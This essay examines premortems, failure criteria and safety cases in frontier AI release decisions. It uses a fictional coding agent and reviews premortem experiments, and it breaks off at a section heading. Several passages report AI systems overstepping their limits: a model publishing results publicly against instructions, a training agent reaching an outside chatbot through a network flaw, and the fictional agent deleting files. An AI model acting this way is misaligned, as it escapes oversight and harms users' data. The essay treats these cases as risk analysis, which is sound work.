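# Premortems, failure criteria and safety cases in decisions to release frontier AI models

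## What a release decision involves and what the three tools are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A release decision is the choice of who may use such a model and under which restrictions. Companies that train these models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, usually make this decision twice, first when their own staff start to use the model in their work (internal deployment) and again when customers or the public do (external deployment).

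Frontier models now write software, browse the internet and work for hours with little supervision, so a wrong release decision can cause damage well outside the lab. Three tools, all older than the AI labs, could help the people who make it. In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. A failure criterion is a test result, written down in advance, that would stop, delay or restrict the release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. All three take time and produce documents. It is less clear whether they help people find real risks and change decisions, or only make a decision look careful.

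### From training to public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's development and release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, and it relies on different protections as more people gain access.

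| Stage | Who uses the model | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, for training and testing | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation, monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for everyday work | The internet, staff chat, source code, internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | A much wider range of tasks and environments | Alignment, classifiers, investigation after the fact |

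Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and a classifier is a program that flags or blocks dangerous requests and actions. OpenAI does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm during research, because the model has not finished its safety training and researchers may run it at a scale that few customers would. In one case, they set 10,000 agents (copies of a model that take actions on their own) to work on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

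Giving staff access to a model gets less public attention than a launch, but OpenAI treats it as a large change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞, because the model leaves its isolated environment and can affect the company's own systems. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model bypasses security restrictions and replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model tends to behave. A public launch adds users who want the model to do harm. For a launch, OpenAI runs automated attacks on its safeguards, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, reviews the alarms from staff use, and publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests.

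Anthropic followed a similar path with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested very strong abilities, and Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread staff use. Staff gained access on 24 February. Further testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that only a small group of partners would get the model, for defensive security work.

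A release decision usually covers how to release a model as well as whether to release it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, restricted access and access hosted on the developer's servers among the options, and notes that different levels of risk may call for different ones. A lab can also vary the safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

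Outsiders see much less of internal deployment than of external deployment. When a public product misbehaves, users and journalists notice, and the company often responds. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that staff use produces no such signal. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that labs report on the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of the models their staff use. Until labs do so, almost everything outsiders can say about their deployment decisions concerns external deployment.

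### What the people who decide get to see

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a release needs. Company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists their evidence as model evaluations (standardised tests of what a model can and will do), expert advice, outside research, experience with earlier models and investigations of incidents. For some evaluations, the company fixes in advance the score that would suggest a dangerous capability. If the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model without further measures. Otherwise, staff write down why the risk is acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer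 hold.

A release decision still depends heavily on judgement. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find better tools and techniques. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, so someone has to decide how much weight to give a reassuring score against a worrying anecdote.

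Most of the evidence also comes from the organisation that wants to release the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, though outside evaluators contributed to the launch decision. Labs run some tests on versions that differ from what customers will get, such as snapshots from different points in training and versions without safeguards. Testing without safeguards gives a better view of the model's underlying abilities, but a result for one version is only indirect evidence about another.

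Tests can also miss what happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it took unwanted actions that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

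### Why some failures are hard to reverse

The same model made a small mistake that nobody could fully undo. Staff had told it to post the results of an experiment only in the company's chat system, but it also submitted them to a public software project where people compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a rival company's model.

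The leaked technique was useful and hurt nobody, but customer passwords or working attack code would have spread just as easily. A lab that hosts a model on its own servers can cut off access, but it cannot undo what the model has already sent, deleted or published. If the lab has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot cut off access either, because anyone who downloaded them keeps a working copy.

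The speed of the response also matters. According to 日本時事新聞, in September 2026 OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot through a network flaw. A person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system also now stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, but the agent may already have acted by then.

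David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty in the early 1980s. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) cites his dilemma: while a technology is easy to change, nobody can foresee why it will need changing, and once the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. A lab can respond by releasing in small steps, so that the technology stays easy to change for longer, which is the lesson OpenAI drew from its long-running model. Or it can try to learn more before each step, which is the purpose of the three tools. Labs that release in small steps still need advance analysis, since the public submission happened during a step that was already small.

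### An invented example

Larkfield, a fictional lab, plans to offer Joist, an agent that writes and runs code, to 2,000 businesses in three weeks. A customer gives Joist access to its code and cloud servers, describes a job and can leave it running overnight. A committee of five will decide whether to release it.

The committee has two pieces of evidence. In the lab's main safety test, Joist completed 1,000 tasks, each shorter than an hour, without taking any destructive or unauthorised action. About 300 staff have also used Joist for six weeks, and two of them reported that it deleted files it had no reason to touch. Both incidents happened in overnight sessions, and both times the files were restored from a backup.

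Finding no destructive actions in 1,000 test tasks is weaker evidence of Joist's safety than it sounds. If Joist takes a destructive action in a fraction *p* of tasks, and tasks are independent, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is about 5% for *p* = 0.003. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore cannot rule out a rate of up to about three in a thousand. If customers run 20,000 tasks a day, that would mean up to about 60 destructive actions daily. This bound does not cover overnight jobs, because it holds only for tasks that resemble the test tasks.

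### The three tools

A premortem is a way to identify what could go wrong with a plan. A leader tells the team that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. At Larkfield, the committee might imagine that it is six months after launch and Joist has been a disaster, and one engineer might write that it wiped a customer's database overnight. Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for explaining a future event as if it had already happened. The premortem is one kind of prospective failure analysis, which includes any structured attempt to work out in advance how a chosen course could fail. People may need this structure. Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 papers from a leading AI conference that had asked authors to discuss possible harms of their work. Some authors considered harm only in relation to war, governments or mass disaster, and others were certain that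 no harm would follow. The study did not test premortems, but it suggests that simply asking experts about harm can produce superficial answers.

The failure criterion specifies what result would stop the release. It needs a test, a result and a consequence, all fixed before anyone sees the data. Larkfield might write: "If Joist deletes any file outside its assigned folder in 500 overnight sessions, we postpone the launch." Putting a dated copy on record before testing, which is called pre-registration, makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended in 2023 that labs set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the elements such policies share. Labs publish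 their thresholds in safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards required for particular capabilities or risks. Crossing a threshold does not always stop a release. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* describes the consequence as stronger safeguards for the release.

A safety case sets out why a developer believes a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives it four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope within which the argument holds. The developer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and must argue otherwise. A list of completed tests is not enough, because the developer must also explain why the results mean that the risk is acceptable. Larkfield's case might rest on the claim that customers can always restore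 deleted files. A reviewer would then look for a defeater, a specific reason why the claim might be false, such as Joist having permission to delete the backups as well. A safety case covers one system in one setting, unlike a safety framework, which covers all of a lab's models. Full safety cases are still an ambition at OpenAI, which calls them a "north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

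### Four ways to judge whether a tool works

People who say that one of these tools "works" may mean quite different things. Four measures keep the meanings apart.

1. Does the tool find more real risks? A longer list is no improvement if the extra items could never happen. The items that count are those that testers can reproduce or that later occur.
2. Does it correct confidence? The aim is a belief closer to the truth, which may mean more confidence or less. The opposite is false assurance: confidence that rises because of an activity that could not have revealed a problem. Larkfield's committee would fall into it by trusting the one-hour tests as evidence about overnight jobs.
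3. Does it change the decision? The lab might stop, delay or narrow the release, or add a safeguard it would otherwise have left out.
4. Does it reduce harm? Fewer or milder failures must follow than would have happened without the tool.

A tool that succeeds on one measure may fail on the next. Suppose a premortem at Larkfield turns up the overnight deletions. The committee may stay confident anyway, because 1,000 clean tasks seem like stronger evidence than two complaints. Or it may become worried but still launch on time, because the sales team has already promised a date. It may even postpone the launch, spend the extra weeks repeating the one-hour tests, and then release the model with the same flaw.

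A failure criterion can change a decision without uncovering any new risk, because the lab committed to it beforehand. A lab can also make a cautious decision for reasons unrelated to its formal procedure. For example, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release, but stated that the requirements of its own safety framework were not the reason.

Reduced harm is the hardest to show, because it requires comparison with a release that never happened. OpenAI came close to such a comparison when it replayed a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. With the new safeguards in place, it caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. This is decent evidence for the safeguards but not for advance analysis, because staff had discovered the failures by using the model. For safety cases, Buhl and colleagues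 found little empirical evidence of effectiveness in any industry, although most practitioners consider them effective. Practitioners may well be right, but a safety case can raise their confidence without making anything safer, so their opinion doesn't show that safety cases reduce harm.

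## Controlled experiments on the premortem

The premortem is the easiest of the three tools to test in a laboratory, because an experimenter can give two groups the same plan, tell only one group that the plan has failed, and compare what the groups write. Several research teams have run such experiments, most since 2007. They usually counted the reasons people gave or asked how confident people felt, and rarely observed what happened when someone carried out the plan.

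### Klein's procedure

Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, made the method popular with a short magazine article. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, argues that projects often fail because people with doubts keep quiet while the team is still planning. The exercise he proposes fits into one meeting:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
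2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally consider impolitic.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody else has given. The turns continue until the group has recorded every reason.
5. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

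In Klein's premortem, the leader asks what did go wrong with the plan, rather than what might go wrong, as in an ordinary review. Finding fault with the plan then becomes everyone's job and no longer looks like disloyalty. Because people write before anyone speaks, the most senior person's opinion is less likely to shape the list of reasons.

At Larkfield, the committee head might open by announcing that it is six months after launch and most of Joist's 2,000 customers have cancelled. After five minutes of writing, the product manager reads out that Joist ran up enormous cloud bills. A security engineer wrote that it filled a customer's disk at three in the morning and deleted their records to make room. The head of support wrote that nobody at Larkfield was on duty that night. Afterwards, the product manager adds a spending limit and a night shift to the plan and asks for a test of overnight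 sessions.

Two staff members had already reported deleted files, so nobody in that meeting needed new information. The exercise collected things that individuals knew or suspected but had not told the group. Klein's real examples are similar. One team was preparing algorithms for military air-campaign planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a much faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention. In another organisation, a senior executive wrote in the premortem that the team had run out of time to prepare a business case before a company review. Nobody had mentioned time limits in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

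These stories make the method plausible, but they don't show that it works better than other kinds of meeting. Both teams had just had a kickoff, and any second meeting that invited objections might have brought out the same problems. Klein also had a strong incentive to pick successful examples.

The procedure does not produce a decision. The project manager, who may have the most to lose from a delay, reviews the list alone and does not have to act on any item or tell the others which ones were dropped. If nobody keeps the list, an outsider has nothing to check later. Klein now teaches three variations on the method in ShadowBox Training's online course *The Power of Pre-mortems*. One adds a ranking of the possible failures, another looks for routes to success, and a third weighs the risk of going ahead against the risk of doing nothing. A ranking would help Larkfield's product manager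 choose what to fix first, but the committee would still have to decide whether to launch.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

People who recommend premortems often cite a figure of 30%. In his article, Klein writes that a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that prospective hindsight increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He cites no other research in the article.

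*The premortem*, a chapter that reviews the evidence for the technique, reports that people in a study by Mitchell and her colleagues gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their result cannot show that people identified more of them correctly.

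The word "correctly" adds a lot. Suppose Larkfield's committee would normally list ten reasons why Joist might fail, of which four describe real flaws. With 30% more reasons, the list grows to 13. If none of the three extra reasons describes a real flaw, the committee still knows of only four, and the share of its reasons that describe real flaws falls from 40% to 31%. If all three do, it knows of seven real flaws, 75% more than before. Both outcomes are consistent with the 1989 result.

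Later writers have changed the claim again. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of how to help patients at a health centre stop smoking, credits the 1989 research with improving "the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%". This turns a finding about the length of a list into a claim about the ability to predict the future. A release committee member who believed it might reasonably treat a premortem as a forecast.

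It also matters which part of the instruction produced the extra reasons. *Back to the Future*, by Mitchell and her colleagues, has "temporal perspective" in its subtitle, which suggests that looking back from a later date helps. *The premortem* attributes the gain to certainty. An instruction can use one without the other. "Joist's launch will fail in March; explain why" describes a certain event in the future, while "Joist may have failed last March; explain why it would have" describes an uncertain event in the past. Klein's instruction combines certainty with the past tense, so a team that follows it closely gets both. If certainty is what matters, a leader who softens the announcement to "imagine that this might have gone badly" would lose most of the benefit, even with the verbs in the past tense.

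### Effects on confidence

Klein also claims in his article that a premortem will temper the attitude of people who are too invested in a project. Three years later, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested a version of that claim in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. They asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. They divided the students among five conditions: a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a general critique and a control. These descriptions of the conditions come from *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018), a business-school project that reviews premortem research.

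According to *The premortem*, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons or cons only. The cons-only students also looked for faults, so a negative frame of mind cannot explain the whole difference. Veinott and her colleagues attribute the difference to assuming that failure is certain and focusing on the reasons for it.

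All the students then proposed solutions to the problems they had found, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. This increase may be reasonable, since a plan with its faults repaired deserves more trust, but nobody had tested the repairs when the students rated their confidence. Larkfield's committee could likewise gain confidence from an untested repair, such as requiring Joist to ask for confirmation before it deletes anything. That confidence would be false assurance, because no customer is awake to answer at three in the morning, and Joist might treat the silence as consent.

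The fall in confidence is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The students judged a plan on paper, so there was no outcome to compare their ratings against. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were sufficiently overconfident before. Suppose a committee's confidence in a successful launch falls from 90% to 70%. If the true chance of success is 60%, the premortem has helped. If it is 80%, the committee is as far from the truth as before, and if it is 90%, the committee's estimate was right and is now too low.

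In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott later repeated the confidence test with a different plan and a new comparison. They showed 53 students an email in which their university reported a possible security breach and gave everyone five days to change their password or lose access to the network. One group imagined that the plan had failed completely, another imagined that it had succeeded completely, which the researchers call a "promortem", and a third did an unrelated task. All the students rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after their task.

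Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = .024) and large by the usual conventions (*d* = 0.81, or about four-fifths of a standard deviation). Only the premortem group differed from the group that did the unrelated task. Without that comparison, a gap between imagining failure and imagining success could be explained by imagined success raising confidence. The result agrees with the flu experiment, though some of the same researchers worked on both and this sample was much smaller.

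In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem on the same plan, some alone and others with a period of group discussion. Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence and concluded that working in a group did no harm. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. With about 21 people in each condition, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a real advantage for either arrangement. The reported test statistic (*F* = 0.85) also does not match the *p*-value of .772. An *F* of 0.085 would match, so the decimal point was probably misplaced, but the result is not significant either way.

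### Whether people find better risks

A release committee needs to know about real flaws, and confidence ratings do not measure whether a premortem finds them. The best experiment on this question, *How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016), used experienced professionals and a plan based on a real project. A "black swan" here is a hard-to-predict risk that could be catastrophic. The 101 participants were programme managers and engineers who, according to Dickinson, came from government and the defence industry. Of these, 51 worked in teams that used a premortem and 50 in teams that used brainstorming, in which people call out ideas and build on each other's.

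In the experiment described in *The premortem*, researchers randomly assigned people to teams of four to six and trained each team in one technique. Every team then received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. A contact fuse sets off the explosive when the torpedo hits something, and a proximity fuse sets it off when the torpedo comes close enough. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

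Observers recorded how often people raised new risks, developed a colleague's idea, offered a different perspective or criticised a suggestion. Participants also filled in a survey about how well they had worked together. A panel of senior faculty, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored every risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both. The panel judged the recommended changes in the same way, with usefulness in place of plausibility. It also checked which teams had named the risks that the people running the historical project had missed.

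The premortem teams did better on all three products of the exercise, identifying significantly more quality risks, recommending better changes and naming the historical black swans more successfully. Gallop's dissertation, also called *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem outperformed brainstorming in "three of the hypothesis tests".

The match with the historical case is the strongest part of this evidence. Experts can mistake an imaginative story for a likely one, but the torpedo's problems had happened, so a premortem team that named one had found a risk that its predecessors had missed.

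It is still a single case, and the sample is smaller than it looks. People in the same team hear each other's ideas, so one talkative expert can improve the results of five colleagues. The fair comparison is therefore between teams. With four to six people in each, 101 participants make roughly 18 to 24 teams, or about 9 to 12 for each technique. The premortem was also probably new to many participants, while all of them had brainstormed before, and people tend to make more effort with something new.

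*Impact of the type of audit team discussions* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009) reports an earlier experiment in which 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms thought of ways a client's accounts might conceal fraud. According to Dickinson, the auditors who used a premortem identified more and better risks than those who used brainstorming. Auditors search for fraud professionally, so the benefit does not seem to depend on participants being new to the task.

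The premortem's advantage may shrink when the comparison method also makes people think about failure. In 2017, researchers at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with a worst-case method, in which people describe the worst thing that could happen. In one experiment, 72 members of university organisations reviewed their own group's plan for an engineering task. The number of reasons or solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods. In another experiment, 82 people reviewed a complex plan that was new to them, and those who used the premortem gave more reasons.

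In both experiments, the reasons fell into different categories depending on the method. A team might therefore get more from using both methods than from repeating either, although neither experiment tested this. People reviewing their own plan gained no extra reasons from the premortem, unlike participants in the other experiment. This may matter for release committees, which always review their own organisation's plan, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure that ownership of the plan explains the contrast.

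### What people did afterwards

A longer or better list helps only if somebody acts on it. The Michigan researchers came closest to measuring the effect on performance. In a third experiment, 52 Army cadets worked in small teams on six field exercises with little time to plan. Each team used a short premortem for half of the exercises and its normal military method of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to become fixated, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. Unlike most of the other experiments, this one showed a benefit when people acted on the plan. However, the exercises were short physical challenges, and the cadets saw the consequences of a mistake almost at once.

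By far the largest set of studies is less encouraging. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) recruited 2,345 people online for three pre-registered studies and a pilot. In each study, participants made a prediction or set themselves a goal, and most then listed at least two reasons for an imagined outcome.

| Task | Participants | Paid according to results |
|---|---|---|
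| Predicting basketball playoffs | 937 | Yes |
| Predicting fantasy football results | 708 | Yes |
| Reaching a health goal | 615 | No |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

Every study compared the premortem with two of three alternatives. In a "preparade", people imagined a good outcome. In a "preflection", they imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad. In the control condition, they did nothing. Participants also had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction, and they rated how well they expected to do.

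The premortem again reduced confidence, especially compared with the preparade. It also made participants more likely to blame failure on causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than on causes within it, such as their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than anyone else to act to improve their results. Gandhi and colleagues describe the shift in blame as a self-serving bias and advise caution before adopting the premortem as a remedy for overconfidence.

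Their warning seems right for a lab, although someone who blames luck for a bad basketball prediction may be correct, because luck decides many games. The same habit would do more damage at Larkfield. If the committee writes that customers ignored the instructions or that a rival cut its prices, it may be describing real causes of failure, but neither points to a change in Joist, as "We let Joist delete backups" does. A leader could ask each person for at least one cause that the team controls, although Gandhi and colleagues did not test that instruction.

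The lack of action is the more serious finding, because the studies were large enough to detect fairly small differences. Teams might still behave differently, since these participants worked alone on personal goals and had no colleagues to check later whether they had fixed the problem.

A later study, *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), observed ten teams, with 68 members in all, that were spending a year making computer games. Early in the project, each team rated its design, held a premortem and revised its plan. The teams found an average of 17.8 different reasons their game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent those failures.

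Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines. Most teams proposed solutions to the problems they found, but according to Roose and colleagues, surprisingly few simplified their designs. Cutting levels means giving up something the team wanted to build. Release committees face the same kind of choice, since a new monitoring tool is easier to accept than a delay or a smaller launch. The study shows that a team can identify a problem, write down a remedy and then keep the original plan. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the premortem made teams more or less willing to cut.

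Students in a university course seem to have responded better to the premortem. Dickinson describes a 2017 study of 187 undergraduates in six classes. Teams that held a premortem became better at seeing each other's perspectives and took steps to improve their results. A student team can often improve its results by meeting more often or starting earlier, which is a much smaller change than removing half of a game.

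### The premortem on the four measures

The experiments most strongly support using the premortem to produce more reasons and lower confidence. Neither effect is quite what the four measures require.

| Measure | Closest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more real risks | Gallop and colleagues: more success in naming risks missed in a historical project | One case, about 20 teams |
| Corrects confidence | Veinott and colleagues, Keysor and colleagues, Gandhi and colleagues: confidence falls | No test of whether people's beliefs moved closer to the truth |
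| Changes the decision | Gallop and colleagues: better changes on paper. Gandhi and colleagues: no extra action | No real choice to stop or delay a project |
| Reduces harm | Army cadets: fewer fouls | Short exercises with quick feedback |

Some organisations claim more than this. Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, for example, lists fewer failures from blind spots among the method's benefits. Supporting that claim would require comparing similar projects with and without premortems through to their end, and only the study of cadets comes close. Reports from practice can cover larger projects, as in EFCOG's *Premortem Best Practices*, which reviews 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, but they cannot show what the same teams would have found by another method.

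The research is also easy to miss. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, a paper on how emotions affect judgement, calls the premortem a possible remedy for overconfidence but reports finding no empirical evidence on it. Much of the evidence is in conference papers, posters and student theses. Such work can be sound, but it usually gets less scrutiny than a journal article, and small studies that found no effect are especially likely to go unpublished.

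Even with more participants, the flu and password experiments would leave out the problem that the premortem is supposed to solve. Klein designed it for people who have reservations about a plan and are afraid to voice them. The students in these experiments assessed a plan that somebody else had made. They had not spent a year on it, and they had no bonus at stake and no boss to offend. The effect in an AI lab could be larger than in these studies, because engineers have more unspoken doubts. It could also be smaller, if they are still afraid to write down the most damaging doubts when the project manager will read the list.

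An experiment that compares a premortem with doing nothing can't show whether any benefit comes from imagining failure or just from spending more time on the plan. In *Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023), 119 teams of three solved puzzles, and some of them first held an "event preview", a structured discussion of what they wanted to achieve and how. The preview showed promise for improving both performance and communication, even though it did not ask anyone to assume failure. When a premortem beats doing nothing, the whole advantage may therefore come from the discussion rather than from imagining failure.

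The premortem beat brainstorming and lists of cons, which are tougher comparisons. But a frontier lab already pays specialists to attack the model, runs standard tests for dangerous abilities and studies its own staff's complaints. None of the experiments measured what a premortem adds to that work. For Larkfield, a useful trial would give two similar committees the same test results and the same two reports of deleted files, and have only one hold a premortem. The experimenter would record which committee asked for overnight tests and whether either moved the launch date.

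## Experiments on why imagining failure can help or mislead

In the premortem trials, people who imagined failure usually gave more reasons for it and became less confident in the plan, but the trials rarely show why. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the individual parts of the exercise: arguing against one's own view, imagining an event that has not happened, searching for many reasons, and reading a list of possible causes. Some of these make judgement more accurate and others can distort it. Most participants in this research had no stake in the answer, so the few studies of people who did are especially relevant to a lab that wants to release a product it has built.

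### Arguing against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was right. The researchers then measured how well calibrated these estimates were. A well-calibrated person who says "70%" is right about 70% of the time. Most people are overconfident. In earlier studies, only about 75% of the answers that people gave a 90% chance of being right were correct.

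In the first experiment, 73 people answered ten questions in the normal way. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. They were much better calibrated on the second ten, but still overconfident about the answers they felt surest of.

A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which kinds of reasons improve calibration. Everyone chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. Only the people who wrote just a contradicting reason became significantly better calibrated. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, probably because people already had one in mind. Writing one of each did not help significantly either, and the contradicting reasons in that group often only qualified the supporting ones.

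This is a problem for ordinary lists of pros and cons. A Larkfield engineer asked for one argument on each side might write "Joist passed 1,000 tests" and then "the tests were short, but they covered the most common jobs". If asked only for a reason not to launch, the same engineer would need one that stands on its own, such as the deleted files.

People also found the task hard. Of the 66 who had to argue against their own answers, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, even though the subject was trivia. Someone who has spent two years building Joist has far more reason to list its merits instead, so a leader should check that each item is a reason for failure.

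In the first experiment, people's confidence in an answer also rose with the strength of their first reason for choosing it (a correlation of 0.66), but was unrelated to the strength of their reasons against it. Writing down objections seems to have lowered confidence in general, but no more when they were strong than when they were weak. A premortem might likewise make a release committee a little more cautious, whether it turned up a cosmetic fault or a disastrous one. The committee would still need a separate step to judge how serious each fault is.

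*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared this kind of exercise with a simple appeal to fairness. One experiment looked at how people interpret new evidence on a social issue, and the other at how they test their impression of someone's personality. In both, people who considered the opposite possibility showed less bias than people told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Larkfield's chair will therefore probably achieve little by asking for objectivity at the start of the meeting.

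The technique can also work on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected by it. At Larkfield, the obvious anchor is the count of zero destructive actions in 1,000 test tasks.

### When people want a particular answer

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested people who had more at stake than they would in answering general-knowledge questions. They divided 98 business students into pairs and made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded. They then tried to negotiate a settlement that would affect their course grades.

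Half of the pairs first listed the weaknesses in their own case. In the pairs that didn't, plaintiffs predicted that the judge would award about $22,000 more than defendants predicted, and 35% failed to settle. In the pairs that did, the gap was under $5,000 and 4% failed to settle. In earlier experiments by the same group, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they weren't biased themselves.

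The students had not chosen their side, so about an hour in a role was enough to produce the bias. This part of the finding is fairly secure, since Spamann (2024) cites a 2019 replication of the original experiments, in which students with randomly assigned roles overestimated the strength of their own case.

The remedy was much less effective with professionals. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to state a minimum goal for a real case and estimate their chance of achieving it. A randomly chosen group first had to give reasons why they might fail. Average confidence was 64.3% in both groups. The lawyers achieved their goals in only about 57% of cases, and those with more experience were no better calibrated.

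Given the group sizes and the spread of the answers, the data rule out an average fall in confidence of more than about four percentage points, so a small sample does not explain this result. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that people resist the exercise when they are more deeply invested in real cases. The students' instructions also warned them that people in their position tend to expect too much, which could explain the difference. Or the lawyers may have already gone over the weaknesses of their cases many times. If the reason is investment or familiarity with the weaknesses, the exercise may also do little to lower confidence at a lab, where staff are invested in the product and have usually heard the standard objections.

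The researchers asked 212 lawyers for reasons in advance, and 18 declined to give any. About a quarter of the first reasons lawyers gave concerned judges and juries, while only 3.2% concerned the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side. Gandhi and colleagues found a similar preference for outside causes in their premortem studies.

After the cases ended, 66% of the lawyers said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57% had met the goal they originally stated, which the researchers had written down. A lab that does not write down which results it considers unacceptable could later make the same mistake.

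In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) returned to students, with a larger sample of 468 law students. They assigned each student to one side of an injury case and asked half of them to list that side's weaknesses. Listing weaknesses reduced bias in the students' predictions of what a court would award, but not in their views of what settlement would be fair. A release decision involves both kinds of judgement. The committee at Larkfield must predict how often Joist will delete files and then decide how much deletion is acceptable. If the result carries over, a premortem could improve the committee's prediction but leave it as lenient as before.

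### Imagined events seem likelier

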